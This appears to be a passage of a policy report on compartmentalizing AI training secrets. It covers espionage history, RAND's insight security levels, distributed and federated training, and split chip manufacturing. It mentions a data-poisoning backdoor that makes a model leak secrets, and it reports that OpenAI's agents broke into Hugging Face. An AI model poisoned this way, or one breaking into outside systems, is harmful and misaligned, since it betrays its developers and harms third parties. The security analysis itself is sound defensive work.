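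Compartments can also keep information from people who need it. In 1988, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won a fixed-price contract of about $4.8 billion for the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy's carriers. The Pentagon cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, when it was badly overweight and over budget. Lockheed and Northrop had already developed stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, in other secret programmes. The A-12's contractors argued in court that the government had learned from those programmes how to design and build stealth aircraft and had wrongly withheld that knowledge from them.

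The courts never decided whether the contractors were right. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted that judges could not examine the claim without exposing military secrets, and the parties settled in 2014. The contractors had a strong financial reason to blame secrecy, and the failure has other possible explanations. A Navy inquiry in 1990 found that cost data had already shown serious trouble and that managers had been too optimistic in what they told their superiors. The A-12 is therefore a plausible but unproven case of harm from compartments. It is better evidence that secrecy can keep the public from learning why a secret project failed.

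The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up to investigate the attacks of September 2001, had much better access to the facts. It reported in 2004 that the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he had a US visa, but did not get him onto a watchlist until August 2001. In June 2001 an FBI analyst showed photographs from Malaysia to agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*. She did not tell them what she knew about Mihdhar, because she believed that restrictions on the intelligence prevented her from sharing it.

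Formal compartments explain only part of this. Officials also misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, and some people did not think to pass information on. The Commission thought that a more determined search might have found Mihdhar and that detaining him could have derailed the plot, though it could not be sure. More generally, it criticized need-to-know for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It recommended a culture of "need-to-share" instead.

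Pentagon officials still complain of too little sharing. John Plumb, then assistant secretary for space policy, said that over-classification could hamper the department's work, according to Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024). Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024) reported that a new policy required a technical reason for giving space programmes SAP status, partly so that allies and industry could have access. The department has also given a group of defence companies broader access to classified programmes, which officials hoped would make contractors more efficient and cost-conscious, according to Everstine's *DOD Formalizes Program Giving Companies More Access to Classified Info* (2021).

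### Manning, Snowden and the administrator's reach

The sharing that followed 2001 also went wrong. The State Department had made diplomatic cables available on the military's secret-level network, where hundreds of thousands of people could read them. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and nearly 500,000 military reports in 2009 and 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. One of the first cables to appear concerned a banking dispute in Iceland, which had nothing to do with her job. She had a top-secret clearance with access to SCI, but the material she leaked was classified no higher than secret. Need-to-know limits on the cables would have prevented much of the loss. After the leak, the State Department cut the network's access to its cable database.

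Edward Snowden's case is more worrying for anyone relying on access lists. He worked as a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii, for a time as a system administrator, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of documents. The House intelligence committee later said he took about 1.5 million, but that figure is disputed, and he gave journalists far fewer. Agency officials told NPR in September 2013 that his job had included moving especially sensitive documents to a safer place on the network, which gave him cover for copying them.

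An access list controls which users can read the files on a computer. It does little to stop the administrator who maintains the computer, can copy its files and may be able to change the list. As an administrator, Snowden could collect documents from many programmes that he didn't need for his work. After the leak, the NSA said it would require two people for certain administrative tasks and cut the number of administrators by about 90 percent. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges.

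### Applying the rules to an AI programme

Much of this system would work for AI with little change. A laboratory could, for example, require a sponsor for every addition to an access list, record in one place what each employee has seen, limit each contractor to named subjects and debrief people who change teams. It could do this without classifying anything, but it would have to enforce the rules through contracts and trade-secret law, which are weaker deterrents than prosecution for espionage.

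The workforce would be harder to fit into these rules. Most employees of AI companies have no clearance, and many are not citizens. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022 about as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China as from the United States. Under the Department of Defense's manual, naturalised and dual citizens qualify on the same terms as other Americans, and security officers may not base a risk assessment on nationality or country of origin alone. Permanent residents do not qualify, and the exception that officials can make for people without a clearance does not extend to non-citizens. Foreign nationals have a separate route, but it depends on agreements between governments, so it suits an allied officer much better than a researcher hired from abroad by an American company.

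Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so a company's own training method doesn't become classified just because it is important. Other laws cover some private inventions, including nuclear-weapon designs, but a programme would mostly depend on contracts that companies were willing to sign. Current policy is also voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, promises collaboration with the private sector. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order creates a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities but rules out mandatory licensing. The government can keep its tests secret under this arrangement while the model remains an ordinary commercial product.

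Even a willing company would have trouble with the closure rules. It can return documents and delete files, but its engineers will still remember a training method that worked, and they may already have used it in the next product. The rule on self-funded research would require permission for that use, but it would be hard to enforce if the same team builds the company's secret and commercial models. Separate teams would make enforcement easier, but the company would have to split its best researchers between them.

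Shared computing clusters cause the most difficulty. AI companies move chips between experiments, large training runs and customers' requests as demand changes, but SAP work can run only on systems and in buildings that officials have approved for it. The programme would have to take over an entire data centre or build its own. Separate compartments on one cluster would still share administrators, and an administrator who can read the storage can copy the datasets, the training code and every checkpoint. Under the billet rules, the office would at least have to count these people. It would also need technical controls to limit what they could take, such as encryption keys that no single administrator holds.

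## Dividing algorithmic knowledge among teams

Splitting an encryption key among several administrators can stop any one of them from copying a laboratory's training code, but any of the researchers who wrote the code could still explain its main ideas in a short conversation.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the American research organisation RAND, treats compartments as the main defence against that kind of loss. Its definition of insights covers ways of building a model and ways of running a finished one more cheaply, but not weights, raw datasets or anything already public.

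### Why methods leak more easily than weights

A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers, but a training method may exist in code, a design document, a chat thread, a slide for executives and the memories of the people who developed it. Each copy needs a different kind of protection, and researchers need most of these copies to do their jobs.

A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise, but some methods fit in a few sentences, and these are not necessarily less valuable. RAND's experts think an idea as compact as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Knowing what failed is also valuable, because a competitor who learns that an expensive approach did not work may avoid the cost of trying it.

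Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of algorithmic knowledge with an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are sixteen months out of date needs four times the computing for the same result, so a pretraining run that costs an up-to-date developer $600 million would cost it $2.4 billion. The estimate covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and may not hold for later years. It also measures progress across the whole field, much of which researchers published openly, so a single laboratory's secrets are probably worth much less than it suggests.

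The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek also used that hardware for other things, but they suggest that finding a good training recipe can cost far more than using it once. Someone who stole the recipe could also apply it to every later model, though they would still need chips, data and competent engineers.

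### RAND's 44 attack routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a method without permission. They took 38 of them from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights and added six:

- drawing information out of employees in apparently innocent conversation
- obtaining it from former employees
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- watching or listening from outside the building
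- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later passes secrets to the attacker

Most of these would be impractical ways to steal terabytes of weights, but a few lines of code or a whiteboard diagram may be enough to convey a method. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers just looked around and obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts. About half the attempts took less than fifteen minutes.

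There is less evidence about knowledge that people take with them in their heads. The example given for former employees is a 2025 indictment, mainly about copied files, of a man accused of uploading technical information from a large American technology firm and leaving to start his own company. Remembering an idea leaves no log entry, so prosecutors and researchers will seldom have good cases to cite.

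The study's ratings come from a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and eight 45-minute interviews that followed it. Ten experts attended the workshop in person and ten took part separately. They judged whether each class of attacker could use each route and whether defences could counter it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and used the gaps between attack and defence to adjust the levels of protection. Most participants came from security, and only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them.

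The results are therefore expert judgement, and nobody in the study tested the defences by attacking a laboratory. The workshop took place before the models of 2026, whose stronger hacking skills might let an attacker with a small budget do what the experts expected only of a well-funded one.

### The five insight security levels

An insight security level (ISL) is a set of measures meant to stop one grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, along with the matching protections for model weights.

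| Level | Attacker | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know |
| ISL3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Codewords and access limits that computers enforce |
| ISL4 | About 100 specialists with state support, a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys |
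| ISL5 | About 1,000 specialists from a leading state, with years and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings and staff |

The stated confidence in protection is lower at higher security levels. An ISL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an ISL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

A laboratory can choose different security levels for different assets. If it thinks its weights are a more likely target than its methods, it might protect the weights against states and the methods only against ordinary hackers.

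### One question about a secret recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training-process team has a recipe for reaching a given ability with much less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on data curation, has to decide which data to prioritise next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

With almost no security in place, she asks on Slack, the commercial chat service. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who breaks into her account, or anyone else's in the channel, gets a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing.

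At ISL1 the company has good ordinary security, such as encrypted messages, central storage and two-factor authentication. But any employee can open any team's files, so Dr. Chen can still read the full recipe. An attacker with her login can read it too, along with every other team's secrets.

At ISL2, a member of the data team can't open the training team's files. She asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader for what she needs, and the leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker in her account gets the summary and the data team's own material, but not the recipe. The boundary depends on managers' judgement, and a team leader in a hurry might still send the whole document.

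At ISL3, the boundary becomes formal. The training team's compartment is called ALPINE and the data team's is called SUMMIT. The list of what the codewords stand for is secret. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement for their own compartment, and the login system enforces the access list automatically. (The study's overview table puts access lists at ISL2, but its detailed appendices put them at ISL3, where they fit better.) To share work with SUMMIT, a researcher in ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, then sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An attacker who takes over all of SUMMIT's systems gets the summary and SUMMIT's own secrets, and will probably attract attention by asking other compartments for more.

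At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request for the summary. Her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her as the recipient, so investigators can trace the summary to her copy if it turns up at a competitor. The operating system tracks anything she writes from the summary and restricts where she can send it. ALPINE and SUMMIT encrypt their data under different keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't decrypt ALPINE's files.

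At ISL5 the teams work in separate shielded buildings that meet the government's standard for SCIFs, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it over on removable media. An attacker who takes over her account gets no more than before and has no network route to ALPINE. Stealing the recipe would take a separate operation to recruit someone in ALPINE or get into its building.

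An attacker who breaks into Dr. Chen's account thus finds much the same information at ISL2 and every level above it. The higher levels mostly make it harder to reach anything else from her account and easier to notice the attempt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they claim that breaking into SUMMIT at ISL4 or ISL5 reveals nothing about ALPINE, since the summary is still there. One summary may reveal little, but if Dr. Chen asks about a different mix of data every month, the answers together could reveal quite a lot about how the recipe works.

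None of the levels stops a spy who belongs in ALPINE from remembering the recipe, and that loss alone could be very large.

The summary also has to be good enough for Dr. Chen to do her job. If it gives the best proportion of computer code in the data without saying that ALPINE measured it only on small models, she might plan a year of data collection around a number that doesn't apply to the large model. Oak Ridge had a similar problem with its uranium limits until Segrè visited and saw the mistake. At ISL5, Dr. Chen could not visit or telephone ALPINE.

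### Choosing the boundaries

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation choose its own boundaries but give five examples, some of which look much easier to maintain than others.

The best first step is probably to separate techniques for potentially dangerous abilities from general methods. Only a few people need to know, for example, how to set up a model so that it finds flaws in software more reliably. A leak could also be unusually harmful, because techniques applied after pretraining are often cheap enough for a small group to use on a model that anyone can download. The separation will be incomplete, since a general improvement in reasoning may help with dangerous tasks too.

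Existing methods and future research plans can also go in separate compartments. A plan needs protection because it is short and easy to repeat. Most engineers can work without seeing all of it. But the people who write the plan need to know how well current methods perform, so a small group will have access to both.

A boundary between research prototypes and production systems keeps a method from production engineers only until the prototype succeeds, because they then need to know the method to build it into the next model. The boundary protects untested ideas and records of failure, but the most valuable methods are the most likely to cross it.

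Another suggested boundary separates techniques for running models efficiently from details of the servers and software that run them. This is awkward in practice because how a system stores the intermediate results of a conversation affects how it should group and schedule users' requests, and engineers often design the two together. If they were in different compartments, the engineers in each would need frequent summaries of the other's work.

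Network design and data processing are even harder to separate. One insight the study lists is that, for a fixed amount of computing, developers had often built models that were too large and trained them on too little data. A design team that knew nothing about the data supply could easily repeat that mistake. Dr. Chen's question is of the same kind. A team's instructions can go out of date without its knowing, as with the metallurgists at Los Alamos, and in AI that can happen whenever somebody finishes an experiment.

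A laboratory can record for a few weeks which teams ask each other for technical details, then put boundaries where few questions cross. A method that would improve every model for several years is probably worth a compartment of its own, but one that works on only one model family, or that competitors will find within weeks, may not be.

The laboratory then has to check the result for each employee, which it can do by estimating the completion cost from everything that person has ever had access to, including past projects. At ISL5, moves between the most sensitive compartments are rare and need a formal review, sometimes followed by a waiting period. Waiting helps only if the methods the employee already knows soon go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule against working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once is especially hard on AI research,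 because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

### What laboratories do

The best-known example of internal compartments at a laboratory is OpenAI's "information tenting". The policy limits employees to projects for which they have specific clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only staff with access to the project could discuss it with the team. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the policy also restricts what employees may discuss in shared spaces.

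These accounts all summarise one Financial Times report of July 2025, so they don't confirm one another. The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025). OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says that OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The company said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and denied that a particular incident had prompted them. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which tents inside the company would not prevent.

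Tenting goes further than the informal habits of ISL2, because access depends on clearance for a named project. Whether it meets ISL3 depends on details missing from the press accounts, such as whether OpenAI's computers enforce the boundaries and whether anyone monitors what crosses them. The same accounts describe fingerprint scanners and offline computers, which resemble ISL4 measures. But the levels are cumulative, so a company can have a few ISL4 measures without meeting ISL3.

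RAND's scale includes limits on researchers' travel at its top levels, ISL4 and ISL5. Such limits may already exist in China. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek makes employees hand over their passports and no longer lets them travel abroad freely.

More recent security work at OpenAI separates models from outside networks but doesn't necessarily change which employees know which methods. After its AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some uses of its most capable models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code, and then restored them in more isolated conditions.

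Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage severe risks. A promise to compartmentalize development would belong in these documents, but outsiders would have trouble checking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would be well placed to compare an access list with what employees can open. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a laboratory's actual security could be better or worse.

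This assessment's information security category covers the theft or escape of models, so a company could do well in it by guarding its weights, even if every researcher knew every method.

Breaking a promise in these documents may now have legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. An auditor could fairly easily test a promise that no employee has access to both the training recipe and the data pipeline by comparing two lists of names, but a promise to share sensitive research "as appropriate" is so vague that a company could hardly break it.

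## Dividing the data and the training run among performers

Even if no employee has access to both the training recipe and the data, the training cluster still holds both. A programme with several contractors might therefore try to divide the training run too, so that each performer's data or chips stay on its own premises. Engineers already have several ways to do this, but they developed most of them to reduce network traffic or protect data owners' privacy, not to keep a model secret. Most of these methods hide data or spread the computing, but still give every site, or at least a coordinator, a full copy of the weights.

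Training adjusts the weights by running the model, so a site that trains the whole model needs all of its weights. The usual way to share the work among many machines is data parallelism. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) explains that this method gives every worker all the parameters and a different part of the data. Some researchers want to divide the model itself. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposed models that no participant could extract. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each contributor held only one stage of the model, although services hosted by the researchers' company, Pluralis, saved checkpoints.

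### Federated learning

In federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to several data owners, such as hospitals. Each owner trains the model for a while on its own records, which never leave its computers, and sends back the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to owners with more data, and sends out the new model for another round.

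Every owner therefore sees the whole model in every round, and the coordinator normally has it too. Owners can encrypt their changes so that the coordinator can add them up without reading them, but each owner still needs a readable model to train.

The changes can also reveal information about the records used to produce them. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) note in *FlexOlmo* that federated learning remains open to privacy attacks through these exchanges, and that few developers use it for language models because frequent synchronisation is expensive and the resulting models tend to be worse. A coordinator who never sees the data is also unlikely to find examples that someone has planted in it.

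A partnership between governments may aim to give every member a full copy of the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China build frontier models together, partly so that nobody can cut off their access. It suggests linking data centres across borders for some of the training. It cites as a precedent work by the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on pooling computing while each country keeps its own data. But every national centre that trained the model this way would have the weights, and a thief could steal them from the least secure one.

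### DiLoCo and its successors

Ordinary data-parallel training combines all the machines' results after every batch, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. One round has five steps:

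1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site *m* trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data and ends with weights θₘ.
3. It reports the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The system averages the differences from all the sites and uses the average to update θ, taking some account of the direction of earlier rounds.
5. Every site receives the new θ and starts again.

This is nearly the same procedure as federated learning, but the sites are usually data centres working for one developer. With *H* set to 500, the sites communicate one five-hundredth as often, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss in performance.

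Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them one at a time, which spreads out the traffic. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the need for sites to wait for one another. A central "syncer" collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, updates its own copy of the model and sends back the results. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system with eight sites used 88 percent of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58 percent for the best conventional method they tested.

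These improvements do not reduce the number of full copies. A run with eight sites has one at each site and a ninth on the syncer. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs far less hardware than a training site, so a security team might easily overlook it. Sending the weights in fragments also provides little protection. In the researchers' tests, each site sent one of 24 fragments at every step, so someone who read a site's traffic for 24 steps would get every part of the model, though not all from the same moment. Encrypting the connection would stop the eavesdropper, but the site itself must still be able to read the weights.

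A performer in such a run also needs the network's design and the training settings. The only major input it lacks is the other performers' data, which it no longer needs once it has the weights. In the earlier example with invented figures, its completion cost would fall to 10 percent when pretraining ended.

### The largest distributed runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. A national programme would be closer to the company case, because its contractors would have large data centres with good connections.

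Less public evidence is available about that case. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Mistral Large 4 has about eighty times as many parameters. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Companies seldom disclose how many sites they use, so some may have done larger multi-site runs than Google's.

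Community runs are better documented. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) by participants who could join and leave freely. In March 2026, the researchers called this the largest run of its kind. The model's test scores were broadly comparable with those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

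The Covenant-72B run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is within the range Epoch AI had estimated for the largest earlier training runs over the internet, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. Those runs used roughly a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, and frontier runs have probably grown since then. Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but it doubts that internet runs will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

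Every participant in the Covenant run had a full copy of the model, which did not matter because the developers published the weights anyway. Their method of catching cheats would be harder to use in a secret programme, because a validator needs both the model and samples of a participant's data. The validator checks whether the participant's update improves the model more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data.

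Dividing a run among sites may also make the model worse. Epoch AI reads earlier experiments as showing that going from one site to eight hurts the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Offsetting that in a $600 million pretraining run would cost another $300 million. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight sites and models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, but they were testing their own method, and those models are far too small to settle the question for a frontier run.

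### Branch-Train-Merge

Performers can also train without exchanging anything until they finish. In Branch-Train-Merge, each performer starts with a copy of the same general model and continues training it on its own kind of data, such as computer code. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, the models remain separate. To answer a question, the system runs several of them and averages their predictions of the next token, giving more weight to the models that best predict the text of the question.

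Each performer could in principle keep its model on its own servers and send out only predictions, so that nobody had all the weights. But each would still have a complete general model, improved in one subject, and would see the users' questions.

Other methods produce a single file. A "model soup" averages the weights of the separate models, which gives the coordinator the combined model. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) combines the models into one larger model and then trains it on everyone's data, so the performers have to share their data.

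### How FlexOlmo joins separately trained experts

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI developed with several universities, removes that last stage of shared training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The procedure is as follows:

1. The coordinator trains an ordinary model on public data and gives a copy to every data owner.
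2. Each owner duplicates the part of each layer that serves as the expert. It freezes the original and the rest of the model, and trains only the duplicate on its private data.
3. The owner also creates a router entry, a list of numbers describing the kind of text its expert handles. The entry starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it.
4. The owner sends its expert and router entry to the coordinator but keeps the data.
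5. The coordinator places the experts side by side in one model and combines the entries into a router. It slightly lowers the score of every private expert, because each has learned to compete only with the public expert and not with the other private ones.
6. If the owners agree, they pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, and the coordinator uses these to tune the router.

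In step 2, the owners all train against the same frozen public expert so that their own experts work together later. In a test without this arrangement, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

In FlexOlmo, no data owner sees another's data or expert unless the coordinator, which has all the weights, sends back the finished model. But every owner receives the public model, which accounted for about three-quarters of the training in the experiment. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and each of the seven private experts on another 50 billion. A frontier programme that did the same with its own base model would be giving every data owner the base weights. FlexOlmo is therefore better suited to a programme that starts from a model anyone can download and whose secrets are in the data.

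### How well FlexOlmo worked

Shi and colleagues simulated the data owners. General web text served as the public data, and the seven "private" sets were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The public model had 7 billion parameters, and the finished model had 37 billion, of which 20 billion were active at a time.

They made their most detailed comparison with a smaller version that used only the public data, mathematics, code and educational text. It covered 24 tasks:

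| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.5 |
| One specialised model chosen for each question | 40.0 to 40.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data together, same computing | 46.3 |
| One model trained on all the data together, twice the computing | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart thus reduced performance little or not at all for the same amount of computing. The full version averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge and 42.4 for the public model. The paper reports a 41 percent gain over the public model, but those averages imply about 24 percent.

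Real contractors might do less well. The researchers could see all the data and made sure the sets did not overlap, but contractors with secret data could not easily check for duplicates. The models were also small by frontier standards.

When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. A programme could remove a data owner's expert from the version of the model it gives to staff who are not on that owner's access list.

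An expert can also reveal some of the data it trained on. For each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, the researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1 percent for a model not trained on the mathematics data, 1.6 percent for a model trained on it alone and 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo.

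At a recovery rate of 0.7 percent, an attacker who already knew how each of a million documents began could recover about 7,000 of them. The test used only the models' output, and a coordinator with the weights could try stronger methods. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the weights.

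### Models that stay separate

A programme could also keep its specialised models permanently separate. One performer might run a model that finds software flaws, another a chemistry model, and a third a general model that divides up tasks and sends requests to the other two. Each would see its own model and the requests sent to it, and nobody would need all the weights. The performer with the general model would still see most of the questions and answers.

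Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model use sensitive documents without storing them in any model's weights. Software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's question before the model answers. The documents' owner can check each request and withdraw a document later, which is much harder after a model has trained on it.

Separate models work best when the task divides naturally. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a self-driving car, which can use a separate network for each sensor and then combine the predictions. General reasoning is harder to divide. In the FlexOlmo comparison, sending each question to one specialised model scored lower than using the mathematics model for everything. Small models chose where to send each question,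 and better ones might have chosen more accurately, but a question that needs both chemistry and programming would still go to a model trained for only one of them.

A separated model can also be dangerous on its own. If the flaw-finding model started from a frontier base model, anyone who stole it would have a complete capability.

Developers may also find reasons to combine the parts later. Schiestle and Imbrie describe four cases in which an ability that first depended on several components became part of a single model:

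- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero combined them in a single network and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none.
- Users found that language models did better when told to reason step by step. OpenAI then trained its o1 model to do this without being told.
- Retrieval systems normally use separate components to find documents and write answers. A research system called OneGen does both with one model.
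- Safety researchers built separate controls that adjusted a model's internal activity while it ran. They later used the same idea to train "circuit breakers" against harmful answers into the model itself.

These cases show that such mergers happen and can work well, but not how often. AlphaGo Zero also learned without records of human games, so its single network was not the only improvement. Schiestle and Imbrie found no evidence that OneGen is widely used. They also say that keeping components separate lets developers update one without retraining the rest and gives them more control over how the system works.

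Their report is about innovation policy, not secrecy, but it suggests a problem for a compartmentalized programme. If a single model turns out to be better or cheaper, managers will want to build one, and a rival without compartments can do so freely. The performer that passes requests between the models could distil them into a single new model without access to their weights, by saving the questions and answers and training on them. Contracts should therefore specify who may keep those records and who must approve any training on them.

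## What chipmakers learned from splitting designs between factories and firms

Chip designers often need a factory they don't trust with the whole product. One answer is split manufacturing, in which one factory makes a chip's transistors and another adds the upper wiring, so that neither has the full design. It is a useful precedent for dividing an AI system because researchers have spent years trying to work out the missing wiring from what the first factory holds.

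### How two factories make one chip

A chip can have billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Small groups of them form logic gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as producing a 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Layers of metal wiring above the transistors connect the gates. The lower layers mostly connect neighbouring gates, and the upper layers carry signals across the chip.

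The upper layers of a chip are much easier to make than the lower ones because their wires are further apart. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) gives the wire spacing in one manufacturing process as 130 nanometres in the lowest layer, 280 in the fourth and 1,600 in the ninth and tenth. An older, cheaper factory can therefore make the upper layers of a chip whose lower layers need the most advanced equipment. Few chip designers can afford an advanced factory of their own, which Rajendran and colleagues expected to cost $5 billion by 2015.

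In this arrangement, the advanced factory makes the transistors and up to four layers of wiring. A trusted factory then builds the remaining layers on top, or an integrator receives the two halves separately, aligns and joins them, and tests the result. Both methods have practical problems because the thin wafers can crack in transit and the alignment structures take up chip space.

A factory with the full design could copy it, make extra chips to sell, or add a hidden malicious circuit, known as a hardware Trojan. A factory without the upper wiring can see every gate but not how the main blocks connect, so it should be unable to tell what the chip does, make a working copy, or choose a good place for a Trojan.

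### The Trusted Integrated Chips programme

The chip industry proposed split manufacturing in the early 2000s to reduce waste, because a company could discard defective lower halves of chips before paying for the rest, according to *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018). IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the security programme later.

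The US government made some of its own chips at Fort Meade, Maryland, until 2006, and from 2003 it also used approved "trusted foundries". These could not supply everything it needed, and foreign companies owned or hosted the leading factories, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013). On July 27, 2011, IARPA briefed potential contractors using slides by its programme official Dennis Polla, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (2011). CIO's *US intelligence group wants to change the way chips are made* (2011) explained that offshore factories would make the transistor layers and trusted factories would add the upper wiring. IARPA wanted American universities and companies to be able to use the best commercial factories, confident that the chips matched their designs and that nobody had copied them.

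Research groups made working split chips. Wang and colleagues list a multiplier, an encryption circuit, memory, and a reprogrammable chip with 1.3 million transistors. They report almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5 percent. Some of these chips probably came out of the programme, but IARPA's page describes only the programme's aims, not its results or how it ended.

Making the chips thus seems to have been the easier part. Patnaik, Knechtel and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Concerted Wire Lifting* that the trade-off between cost and security was limiting the method's adoption. In a project that ran from 2018 to 2021, University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers were still looking for a good way to choose the layer at which to split a chip, according to CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems.

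### Guessing the missing wires

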